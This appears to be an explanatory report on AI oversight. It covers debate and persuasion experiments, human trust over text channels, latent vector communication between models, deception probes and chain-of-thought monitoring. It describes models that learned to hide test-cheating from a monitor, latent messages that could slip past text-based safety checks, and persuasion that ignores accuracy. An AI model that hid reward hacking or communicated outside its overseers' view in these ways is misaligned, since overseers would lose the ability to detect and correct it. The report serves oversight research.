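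No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The four estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but fewer than 80 people read debates with any one technique, so the samples were too small to rank the techniques.

The average of 8.6 points is not typical of AI debates. Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six language models and kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the altered side and moved none the other way. All the debates came from four stories, and the interval reflects variation among the judges but not among possible stories. The models used the techniques because they were told to, so the study doesn't show how often training would produce them.

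Few judges noticed the alteration. After giving their verdicts, 30% correctly said which side it was on, and 11% identified the technique. Judges who identified the side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the alteration may have helped them resist it, but judges who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% of the time when it came second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, the true accusation came first in the same two stories and second in the other two, whichever version people read. The difference could also arise if the stories where it came first were easier to judge.

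Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on matters such as motive or opportunity. Directing judges towards physical evidence might help, but these judges chose what to focus on, and the debates that drew attention to physical evidence may have been easier to judge.

### Persuasion by volume

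*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most, the persuader tried to persuade someone of a position on UK policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than that.

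Most of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost immediately, whereas debaters in the first experiment had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers imposed both limits together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered.

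Over a whole conversation, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words, three times the length of a 600-word debate, while the restricted AI wrote about 350. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a reader faced with 37 claims had about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read and reply. A message limit can therefore protect a person as well as a model judge, which Kenton and colleagues had to shield from long critiques.

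The effect on behaviour was also large. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked with an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked with professional fundraisers. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

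These results show that text alone can shift people's views, but not that it shifts them towards the truth, because policy positions have no agreed right answer. The claims made about them could still be true or false, but accuracy seemed to matter little. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People's sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

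## Trust and cooperation when people can only write to each other

Lie-detection experiments measure whether people can tell true statements from lies. Economists and psychologists have also studied what people do after they communicate, such as whether they keep an agreement that either side could profit from breaking. Fiedler (2009) notes that many of these studies find that people who communicate by computer cooperate more than people who can't communicate at all, but less than people who meet in person.

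The reason for this gap matters for oversight. Text may leave out information about who is reliable, in which case a judge who reads a transcript lacks it too. But if text only weakens the feeling of dealing with another person, the judge may not need that feeling.

### Rival accounts of what text removes

In 1976, John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie attributed differences between media to social presence, the degree to which a medium makes the other person seem real and close. On this account, cooperation should fall at each step from a meeting to a video call, to a telephone call, to a written message, even if people say the same things in all four.

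Sara Kiesler, Jane Siegel and Timothy McGuire argued in 1984 that text removes the cues that remind people of social rules, such as a frown or a sign of the other person's rank. If they are right, people who write to each other will participate more equally in discussions, but they will also be ruder, less restrained and more likely to break agreements in games with money at stake.

In Richard Daft and Robert Lengel's 1986 theory of media richness, the effect of a medium depends on the task. A rich medium allows quick replies and several kinds of cue at once, so people can use it to clear up a misunderstanding fast. This should help when they interpret a situation differently, and make little difference when they only need to exchange plain facts. *The Effect of Virtual Communication Channels on Human Behavior* (Sven Walther, 2025), a review of 21 experiments, adds a newer theory about whether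 a medium lets people work together at the same moment. Live chat does this better than email, although both use text.

The communication researcher Joseph Walther objected in 1992 that these theories underrate people's ability to adapt. Writers can put into words what they would otherwise show with their faces. On this view, text carries social information more slowly but not necessarily less of it, so people who write to each other would start with less trust than people who meet in person and catch up over time.

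In 1996 he went further and argued that people can come to think better of each other in text than they would in person. Writers choose what to reveal and can edit it, and readers fill the gaps with favourable guesses. This would be a problem for a judge, whose trust would rest partly on those guesses.

### Why talk should not help, and does

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if all do so. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, used a game with these payoffs:

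| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | Alice 8, Bob 8 | Alice 0, Bob 12 |
| Alice defects | Alice 12, Bob 0 | Alice 4, Bob 4 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice earns 4 more by defecting, but Bob earns 8 more if she cooperates. The same is true in reverse. If both defect, they earn 4 each instead of the 8 each they would have earned by both cooperating. If a share $c$ of all players cooperates, average earnings are $4+4c$.

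In practice, players cooperate much more when they can talk beforehand. *Institutions and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of six decades of experiments, examined nine features of such games and found that communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments for how people play) raised cooperation most. If players cared only about their own money, talking would change nothing, because Alice would do better to break her promise to cooperate whether or not Bob kept his.

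*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 results and measured the effect of communication on cooperation in standard deviations, so that different games could be compared. Communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations overall. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 and written messages by 0.46.

If cooperation is normally distributed, an effect of 1.21 means that a randomly chosen group that has met will cooperate more than a randomly chosen silent group about 80% of the time. With written messages, the figure is 63%, and 50% would mean no effect. Measured in standard deviations, text preserves well under half of the benefit of meeting. But the experiments in a meta-analysis can differ in more than the medium. Balliet also found that communication helped more in larger groups, so the comparison would be distorted if the groups that met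 tended to be larger.

### Chat, telephone, video and meeting in person

In *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*, Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002) had groups of three strangers play the same game through different media. In each of 30 rounds, every player received 30 tokens, worth a cent each, and divided them between a private and a group investment. The experimenters doubled the private tokens. They tripled the group tokens and split them equally among the three players, regardless of who had contributed.

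Each player earns 90 tokens in a round if all three contribute everything, and 60 if all three keep everything. If one keeps everything while the others contribute everything, that player earns 120 and the others earn 60 each. To make cheating more tempting, the experimenters also gave 90 extra tokens every five rounds to whoever had earned the most in those rounds, so a player could gain a lot by holding back even a few tokens.

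The players could communicate after round 5 and every five rounds after that. Some groups met in person, and others used a video link, a three-way telephone call or a text chat. In the main comparison of 62 groups, the chat groups earned significantly less than those in each of the other three conditions, which did not differ significantly from one another. A questionnaire about how much the players trusted each other showed the same pattern.

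Telephone and video gave almost identical results, which is hard to explain with theories that rank media by presence or richness. The video system that Bos and colleagues built had a separate camera and screen for each partner, so that players could make near eye contact and see who was looking at whom, while the telephones were cheap conference sets.

The round-by-round figures show two further effects, which Bos and colleagues call delayed trust and fragile trust. Groups that met in person cooperated at a high level from the first discussion on. Telephone and video groups started lower and caught up. Chat groups hardly improved, and their improvement was not statistically significant.

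Bos and colleagues explain the slow growth of trust by citing Joseph Walther's 1992 account, which predicts such a delay. The account also predicts that text groups eventually catch up, which these groups didn't. They may not have had enough opportunity, because they had only five discussions and the experimenters forbade purely social conversation. Bos and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with mixed results. Three-person groups that used email trusted each other less than groups that met, but the difference shrank over time. Six-person groups that used email never sustained cooperation.

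Trust was fragile. Contributions peaked right after each discussion, then dropped when one player broke the agreement and the others retaliated. Players in chat groups broke agreements significantly more often than players in any other condition. Even in telephone and video groups, contributions fell more sharply between discussions than they did in groups that met in person.

Bos and colleagues attribute this to a weaker awareness of other people, much as Kiesler and colleagues would predict. They conclude only that text makes opportunism more likely when there is something to gain, not that it makes people antisocial. Rocco and Warglien (1996) had already reported a similar pattern in *Computer Mediated Communication and the Emergence of "Electronic Opportunism"*. In their experiment, people who talked face to face kept cooperating, while agreements made by computer collapsed in waves of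 opportunism. They link the collapse partly to a breakdown of the ordinary rules of conversation.

### Does cooperation need a face?

Brosig-Koch, Weimann and Ockenfels (2003), in *The Effect of Communication Media on Cooperation*, ran seven versions of a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. The versions differed only in how players communicated beforehand. None used text, but they separate the effect of hearing other players from the effect of seeing them. According to Sven Walther's description of the results, groups of four that talked by video for ten minutes cooperated over the next ten rounds about as well as groups that met in person. Groups that could only hear each other cooperated significantly less, and less stably.

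People said very similar things in every medium, so differences in content can't explain the result. In one version, players could see the other members of their group but not communicate with them, and they cooperated no more than players who had no contact at all. Seeing each other seems to have helped only when players also discussed how to play.

This conflicts with the finding of Bos and colleagues that a telephone was as good as a video link. The results may differ because their players could talk again every five rounds and repair a broken agreement, whereas the other players talked only before the game. If so, a low-bandwidth channel does less harm when people can use it again.

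Picture quality may matter less than one would expect. In an experiment by Rockmann and Northcraft that Sven Walther describes, the video image changed only every three or four seconds. In one of the two games, video groups still cooperated about as much as groups that met in person. In the other, they did no better than text groups.

Some experiments found no disadvantage for text. When players could punish free-riders, the difference between text and meeting in person was no longer significant. It also disappeared in a version of the prisoner's dilemma with no conflict between each player's interest and the group's, so people had evidently understood the game just as well from written messages. The difference appeared when players could gain by cheating and go unpunished.

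In debate, unlike in most of these games, an opponent can expose a cheater and make them lose. A consultant who argues alone is more like a free-rider whom nobody can punish.

### Where the benefit of meeting comes from

He and his colleagues tried to separate the reasons why meeting helps. In their experiment at the University of Amsterdam, pairs of strangers played one round of the game in the table above. Their analysis covers 276 people in four conditions.

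| Contact before the choice | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | 24% |
| Two minutes of talk, with promises forbidden | 43% |
| Two minutes of unrestricted talk | 77% |

Everyone met their partner. Those in the first condition met after choosing and knew beforehand that they would, so any fear of facing the other person later was the same for everyone.

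The formula given earlier puts average earnings at about 4.8 with no prior contact and 7.1 after unrestricted talk. Seeing the partner in silence added only three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Talk without promises added 19 percentage points, and permission to make promises added another 34.

In the condition with unrestricted talk, 61 of the 74 players made a promise, according to half of the research assistants who coded the recordings. Of those 61, 54 cooperated, compared with only three of the 13 who made no promise. Knowing whether someone had promised therefore provided about 0.22 bits about what that person would do, more than forty times as much as a typical verdict in a lie-detection experiment. Most of these players did not plan to deceive, whereas lie-detection experimenters usually arrange for half of the statements to be lies.

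A promise may bind the person who makes it, and it may also help the listener recognise a cooperative partner. Recognition matters because many people are willing to cooperate if they expect the other person to do the same.

To separate the two effects, He and colleagues asked players how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. Among players with the same expectation, those who had been free to make promises cooperated more often, and He and colleagues attribute the difference to commitment. They estimate that without commitment, 62.4% of players would have cooperated after unrestricted talk, instead of 77%. Commitment thus accounts for 14.6 of the 56 percentage points between the first and last conditions, or 26%, and they attribute the other 74% to recognition.

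This calculation assumes that expectations cause choices. Someone who has already decided to defect may report a low opinion of the partner as an excuse, and He and colleagues can't rule that out. But players who had talked could also partly predict what their partners would do. After unrestricted talk, they rated the probability of cooperation 37 percentage points higher, on average, for partners who went on to cooperate than for partners who went on to defect. After talk without promises, the difference was 16 points, though the evidence was weaker. After silence, it was 2 points, no better than guessing.

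Nobody in this experiment communicated in writing, so it can't show how much of the benefit text would preserve. The results suggest that most of the benefit came from the words themselves, and people can also make promises in writing. But participants may have relied partly on how their partner said those words.

### Typed promises

According to Bicchieri and Lev-On (2007), in *Computer-mediated communication and cooperation in social dilemmas*, communicating by computer raises cooperation, but cooperation is harder to establish and maintain that way than in person. Bicchieri and Lev-On explain this by social norms. Talking draws people's attention to a rule such as "keep your promises" and lets them form expectations about each other's behaviour, and some media do this better than others. Bicchieri and Sontuoso add that once a rule is prominent in a situation, people form beliefs about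 what others will do and what others think they ought to do.

On this view, Alice and Bob can type exactly the words they would have spoken and still feel less bound by them. Researchers can examine this with trust games, in which Alice receives some money and may send part of it to Bob. The experimenters multiply what she sends, and Bob decides how much to return. This separates trust, indicated by how much Alice sends, from trustworthiness, indicated by how much Bob returns.

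Bicchieri, Lev-On and Chavez (2010), in *The Medium or the Message?*, varied the medium and the topics players could discuss before a trust game. The medium made no significant difference to how much the first players sent, but the topic did. The medium did seem to affect the second players. Sven Walther reports that they returned less after a text chat than after meeting in person, in both this experiment and a similar one.

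In a 2004 bargaining experiment, also in his review, players communicated beforehand by video or text and mostly agreed on an equal split. First movers behaved much the same in both conditions, but second movers broke the agreement about four times as often after text as after video.

In these experiments, people trusted typed promises about as much as spoken ones, although typed promises were less reliable. The failure was different in the chat groups studied by Bos and colleagues, where members trusted each other less and had good reason to.

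The pattern is not universal. Lynham's *Communication, Expectations, and Trust* describes a trust game that compared face-to-face talk, Facebook groups and anonymous online chat. The social, emotional and strategic content of the conversation all influenced how much the first players expected to get back. Sven Walther reports that neither trust nor the amount returned differed significantly between players who met in person and those who communicated by text. The players in that experiment talked in groups of four before they played in pairs, which may have affected the result.

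Anonymity could explain some of the conflicting results. Experimenters often forbid people in text chats to reveal who they are, while people who meet can recognise each other later. When one experiment disclosed everyone's identity in every condition, buyers and sellers reached deals about as often in writing as in person. But anonymity does not explain everything, because members of Bos and colleagues' chat groups knew each other's first names and still did worse than the telephone groups.

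### The same words with a voice or a face

When two people talk freely, the medium can change what they say as well as how it comes across. Some experiments avoid this by sending a fixed message in different forms. Sven Walther describes one such experiment by Babutsidze and colleagues. One player had to decide whether to rely on another player, whose later action she could not observe. Before deciding, she received a message from the other player as text, a sound recording or a video.

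Video messages produced significantly more trust than text with the same words. Voice alone did so only when the message contained a promise. The analysis covered only the decision to trust, so it does not show whether people trusted the right people.

Other experiments in the review tested whether people could tell whom to trust. Participants liked to see photographs and videos of the person they might have to rely on, but these improved their predictions of that person's behaviour only when they contained something relevant to the game. In another experiment, people judged attractive partners more trustworthy. A richer message gives the recipient more information, but some of that information is unrelated to the sender's reliability.

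More cues don't always increase a message's influence, either. In a fundraising experiment, potential donors gave nearly 40% more after hearing an appeal than after reading the same words. When they could also see the speaker, they gave only about 20% more than readers, a difference that was not significant. In another experiment, online workers typed less text after a neutral video of their instructions than after the written or spoken version. The researcher who ran it suggests that video can do harm if the speaker's manner doesn't fit the words.

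### When one side is a machine

In all these games, people dealt with other people. An AI system has no face to recognise and no reputation among the players' friends, so the explanations based on social presence may not apply to it in the same way.

In a 2022 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, which Sven Walther describes, participants reported a result that they could misstate for money. They lied significantly more when reporting to a machine than when reporting to a person, but whether they reported by voice or in writing made no significant difference. The effect seems to have come from the presence of a person rather than the sound of a voice, which suggests that a spoken interface alone would not make people treat an AI system as they treat each other.

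This evidence concerns people's honesty towards machines, but an overseer needs to know how much people trust what machines tell them. A machine may not need a voice or a face to gain that trust, since the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were more persuasive than skilled people through text alone.

Joseph Walther's 1996 account fits this result better than theories that describe only what text loses. An AI system can revise everything it writes, respond at once and control what it reveals. But Walther's theory concerns impressions of other people, and the volume and speed of the AI's messages may explain its success even if readers do not idealise it.

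A voice could add to this influence. If people respond to a synthetic voice as Babutsidze and colleagues' participants responded to a human one, they would believe an AI's spoken assurances more readily than its written ones, even though the same voice would read out both right and wrong answers.

### Trust that matches reliability

In a social dilemma, more trust is usually good for the group. For example, if Alice cooperates by giving up 4 so that Bob gains 8, the pair is 4 better off even if Bob cheats her. Researchers therefore have reason to count more cooperation as a success. But a judge who accepts a wrong answer in an AI debate produces no such gain.

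Suppose half of an AI system's answers are right. When Alice reads them, she accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so her verdicts are correct 70% of the time. If the system instead speaks to her in a warm voice, she accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Her verdicts are still correct 70% of the time, but out of every 100 answers she accepts 25 wrong ones instead of 20. If accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, the voice has made her a worse overseer.

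A richer channel would help if it raised the judge's acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. Unrestricted talk did something like this for the players in Amsterdam, who had much higher expectations of cooperation from partners who went on to cooperate than from those who defected. They relied heavily on promises, which were informative because people who intended to defect made them less often. A debater whose only goal is to win would promise honesty every time, so the judge would learn nothing from its promise.

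A limited channel also has different drawbacks when the task is judging. Chat groups in the experiment by Bos and colleagues lost money because they were slow to trust each other, but a judge who doesn't believe a claim until it has passed a check loses only time. A richer medium also doesn't improve every kind of joint work. In an experiment by Brucks and Levav that Sven Walther describes, pairs who worked by video thought of fewer creative uses for a product than pairs who met in person, but were better at choosing their best idea. Choosing among proposals is closer to a judge's work than inventing them, though these pairs were judging their own ideas and nobody was trying to mislead them.

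## What a model's text leaves out of its internal state

A language model's internal state is a large set of numbers that it computes as it reads and writes. Its text contains only a small part of the information in those numbers. Developers can record the numbers, so an overseer could in principle examine more than the text.

### From a vector to a token

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers. From the last hidden state, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

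$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

When the temperature setting $T$ is low, the most likely token gets almost all the probability. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model starts on the next token.

Suppose a model doing a sum gives the digit 9 a probability of 50% and the digit 6 a probability of 45%. If it writes 9, the reader can't tell that 6 was nearly as likely, because the text would look the same if the model had given 9 a probability of 99%.

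At 16 bits each, the 4,096 numbers take up 65,536 bits. A token from Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}256\approx 17$ bits, so the vector is nearly 4,000 times as large. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of methods by which models exchange internal states, similarly gives 15 to 17 bits for a token and more than 40,000 for a hidden state.

### How much of the vector is information

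These figures are capacities, which neither the vector nor the token normally fills. At one bit per character, an ordinary English token of about four characters carries only about four bits.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text one vector can hold. They gave a model a single vector as input and adjusted the vector's values until the model could reproduce a given text from it. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from one vector with 99% accuracy. The model could have predicted many of these tokens without the vector, so they also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction was about 4,900 bits for passages from books and 4,500 for random words, or roughly 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits.

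That is still more than the 3,600 bits in a 600-word debate. But Kuratov and colleagues had to search for the right vector separately for each text, and a model's ordinary hidden states are not tuned this way. The researchers also report that models trained to compress text into vectors rarely shrink it more than tenfold without loss.

A sender can also write more than one token. All 65,536 bits would fit into about 11,000 words of ordinary English, which would take 46 minutes to read. But the judge would then have a list of 4,096 numbers without knowing what they meant. Much of the vector may also concern grammar, topic or the next word, when the judge only wants to know whether the answer is right.

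A model computes its hidden state from the text it has read, so anyone with the same model and text can recompute it. For an ideal reader with unlimited computing power, the hidden state would add nothing to a complete record. It can help a real overseer, mainly because it contains the results of computations that the overseer can't do. In practice, the record is often incomplete too, since a judge may not see a debater's instructions, private reasoning or source.

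### Models that exchange vectors instead of words

In latent communication, models pass each other internal numerical states instead of words. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, tried an early version called CIPHER. Instead of choosing a token, a model sends an average of all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar e=\sum_i p_i\,e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ when a model reads it. In the example of the sum, the receiver gets a mixture of 9 and 6 in nearly equal parts, so the correct digit may survive even if it was the sender's second choice.

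The models in these experiments debated cooperatively, revising their answers after seeing each other's, with no judge. Debates using CIPHER scored 0.5 to 5 percentage points higher than debates in words. With CIPHER, LLaMA2-70B's score rose from 81.1% to 85.0% on arithmetic and from 64.8% to 66.0% on school mathematics. Each of these tests had only 200 questions, so the second gain amounts to two or three questions.

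Pham and colleagues also checked where the gain came from. Debates did about as well as with the full method when models sent averages only where they were uncertain about the next token, but accuracy dropped sharply when they sent averages only where they were confident. This suggests the lost alternatives matter, at least for models that share a vocabulary and are trying to help each other.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, sent the hidden states themselves. In their system, Interlat, one model plans a household task in a simulation and another carries it out. The second model receives the last hidden state behind each token of the plan, through a small adapter trained for the purpose. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model carrying out the tasks, the success rates were:

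| Message to the second model | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Written plan | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| None | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Hidden states from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Random numbers with similar statistics | 65.7% | 64.9% |

The written plan was a weak baseline because it hardly helped on new tasks. A single model trained on complete written plans reached 67.1% on familiar tasks and 64.9% on new ones, which removes about half of the advantage in the first case and most of it in the second. On new tasks, random numbers also did nearly as well as the real message. With the two other receiving models that Du and colleagues tested, random numbers did clearly worse than the real messages, so the messages carried useful information there.

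Interlat answered 36.9% of competition mathematics problems correctly, compared with 34.4% for written messages. A single model trained on full written reasoning did better than both, at 38.4%, and fell behind Interlat only on the hardest problems, by less than one percentage point.

Latent messages can also save time because the sender doesn't have to write everything out. Du and colleagues report that messages of eight vectors were up to 24 times faster than their own full-length latent messages (0.39 seconds instead of 9.19), but this isn't a comparison with text. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that its system, LatentMAS, ran 2.6 to 7 times faster than a version that used written messages and produced 59.4% to 87.9% fewer tokens.

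The saving depends on the hardware. Liu gives the condition as

$$t_{\text{saved}}>t_{\text{setup}}+\frac{S}{B}+t_{\text{align}}+t_{\text{inject}}$$

where $S$ is the size of the message, $B$ the speed of the connection, and the other terms on the right are the times needed to set up the transfer, convert the message for the receiver and insert it. If a message takes up one gigabyte and the connection carries one gigabyte a second, the models must save more than a second of writing and reading before the exchange is worthwhile.

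### Swapping one message for another

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used the message's content, because extra numbers in the right format might help it in some other way. Two teams tested this in 2026 by giving the receiver in LatentMAS a message that the sender had produced for a different question.

LatentMAS sends a key-value cache from a sender to a receiver. The cache holds the numbers a model stores for each token it reads so that it doesn't have to process the text again. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested whether the cache could convey facts that the receiver had no other way to know. The sender read a list that matched four invented names with four invented words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the correct cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With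 a cache from a list that didn't contain the answer, it was right about 24% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among four options. When it received the cache for another question, about 64% of its answers matched that other question's list.

This shows that the cache can convey facts, but not that it conveys more than words can, because the receiver also answered every question correctly when given the list as plain text.

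Cheng and colleagues then tested the receiver on standard questions it could solve alone. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% with either the right cache or the wrong one. In all seven comparisons with Qwen3 models, the team could rule out a difference larger than 2.8 points, the average gain LatentMAS had reported over text. A second family of models also showed no advantage for the right cache, but its results were too uncertain to rule out a difference of that size.

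On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache changed accuracy by only 0.4 points. A developer who tested only the zeroed cache would have seen a large effect without learning that almost none of it depended on the cache's content.

Success in one system doesn't carry over to others. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with private facts on two more systems. In one, which sends about a third of the cache's layers, accuracy was only about nine points higher with the matching cache than with a mismatched one. In the other, which translates the cache from one model to another, they detected no transfer of the facts.

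*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found that both the content of a latent message and the mere presence of one affected accuracy. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a latent message raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15 points. A message from a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points depended on the content (95% interval 0.4 to 12.5). On school mathematics, receiving any message lowered accuracy by about six points and having the right content restored about five, so the message made little net difference.

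Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a latent message to itself, using the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, a message with the right content helped, but the receiver's own message worked at least as well as the sender's.

More recent work gives examples of both real and apparent transfer. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studies models that refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. Removing a hidden message or replacing it with another changed the receiver's answers in the predicted direction. The models needed an adapter trained for the task, and the best time to send the message depended on whether one model's work relied on the other's.

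In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the sending model in Interlat without retraining the connection. A small Qwen receiver's score on competition mathematics fell from 12.0% to 0.7%, about the same as with no message. Their own system connects different models through a third model. Its fast mode is more than a thousand times quicker at this middle step and scored higher on average. But the fast mode builds the receiver's input from the task prompt instead of the sender's hidden states, so its scores were identical whichever model was the sender. Its speed is therefore not evidence of faster communication between the two models.

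### What an overseer loses

When models communicate in words, an overseer can read what they write. On competition mathematics, the text-based version of LatentMAS typically wrote more than 20,000 tokens, which would take about an hour to read. The latent version took fewer than 50 steps, but an overseer can read only its final answer.

CIPHER messages are partly readable because software can replace each averaged vector with the nearest token, but the resulting sentence leaves out the alternatives that made the message more useful than words. Du and colleagues acknowledge that people can't read Interlat's messages directly, which makes it harder to monitor them and find errors. They also note that models could in theory use such messages to get around safety checks that work on language. Zhu and colleagues warn that moderation tools built for text may have trouble inspecting such messages.

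Liu describes tests by Luís Brito and Carlos Baquero in which checks of the visible text missed tampering with a cache. Software can detect tampering by comparing the cache's digital fingerprint before and after transfer. A matching fingerprint shows only that the cache arrived unchanged, so the sender may still have put something harmful in it.

As one compromise, Liu recommends that models send a short written statement alongside the latent message. An overseer can read the statement but needs some way to check that it agrees with the message. Suppose Alice's model writes "use the cheaper supplier" and also sends a vector that makes Bob's model ignore a safety certificate. The statement is true but incomplete, so the overseer has the same problem as a judge listening to a consultant who chooses what to mention.

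### Probes and written descriptions

An overseer can try to read the internal states themselves with a probe, the kind of classifier that Wen and colleagues tried. A probe usually gives each number in the hidden-state vector $h$ a weight and raises an alarm when

$$w\cdot h+b>0$$

where $w$ contains the weights and $b$ sets the threshold. It reduces thousands of numbers to one yes-or-no answer, which suits a judge with little time. The examples that developers train it on determine what question it answers.

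In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B, then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in these tests. The researchers still considered this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

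When deception is rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if it is accurate. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of the deceptive responses and 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 responses, it would find 95 deceptive ones and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. Someone would have to investigate all 1,094 alarms to tell which were real.

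Probes can also fail when errors differ from their training examples, which may be why Wen and colleagues' probe did poorly. If a model's internal state is the same whether it is right or sincerely mistaken, no probe can tell the two cases apart.

*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compares monitors that see only a model's text with monitors that also see the output of a deception probe. It reports that access to the probe helped only slightly. A probe's accuracy on its own can therefore overstate its value to an overseer, who might have caught many of the same lies from the text.

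Other researchers train a model to answer in ordinary language when asked about another model's hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) call such models activation oracles. In their tests, the oracles could recover information a model had learned in training, even when that information did not appear in the text the model was reading. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tasks.

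An overseer can ask an oracle about something nobody had thought to build a probe for. But the oracle's answer is also model-written text, which can be fluent and wrong, and software can't check it against a source passage as it can a quotation. The overseer can test the oracle on cases where the answer is known, or change the hidden state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the oracle's answer implies.

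### Reading the chain of thought

Most current systems that reason before they act do so in a written chain of thought that a developer can record. It is longer than the final answer, and the model usually writes it without an audience to persuade. But it is still text, so it may not include everything that influenced the result.

OpenAI has tested how much reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for two shortcuts by which a model could pass programming tests without solving the problem. A weaker model, acting as the monitor, caught 60% of the cases when it saw only the other model's actions and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought.

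They then penalised the model in training whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to cheat without mentioning it, so the monitor lost the evidence it had relied on. The reasoning text had been informative partly because nobody was rewarding the model for what it wrote there. Training rewards a debater's speeches for their effect on the judge, so they never have this advantage.

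*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), which reports a broader set of OpenAI tests, also found that reading the chain of thought worked better than watching actions alone. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, though it cost more to run. These results apply to the models of 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its newer model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable.

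### More text than people can read

Readable messages help only if someone reads them. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of a case in which AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If each contained 100 words, one person reading 238 words a minute would need about 490 hours, or twelve working weeks, to read all seven million words.

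In an eight-hour day, the same person could read about 1,140 of the messages, or 1.6% of them. If only one message revealed a problem, a random sample of that size would have a 1.6% chance of including it. If 100 did, the chance of including at least one would be about 81%. An overseer can improve these odds by having software choose what to read, but then depends on the software to recognise the messages that matter.
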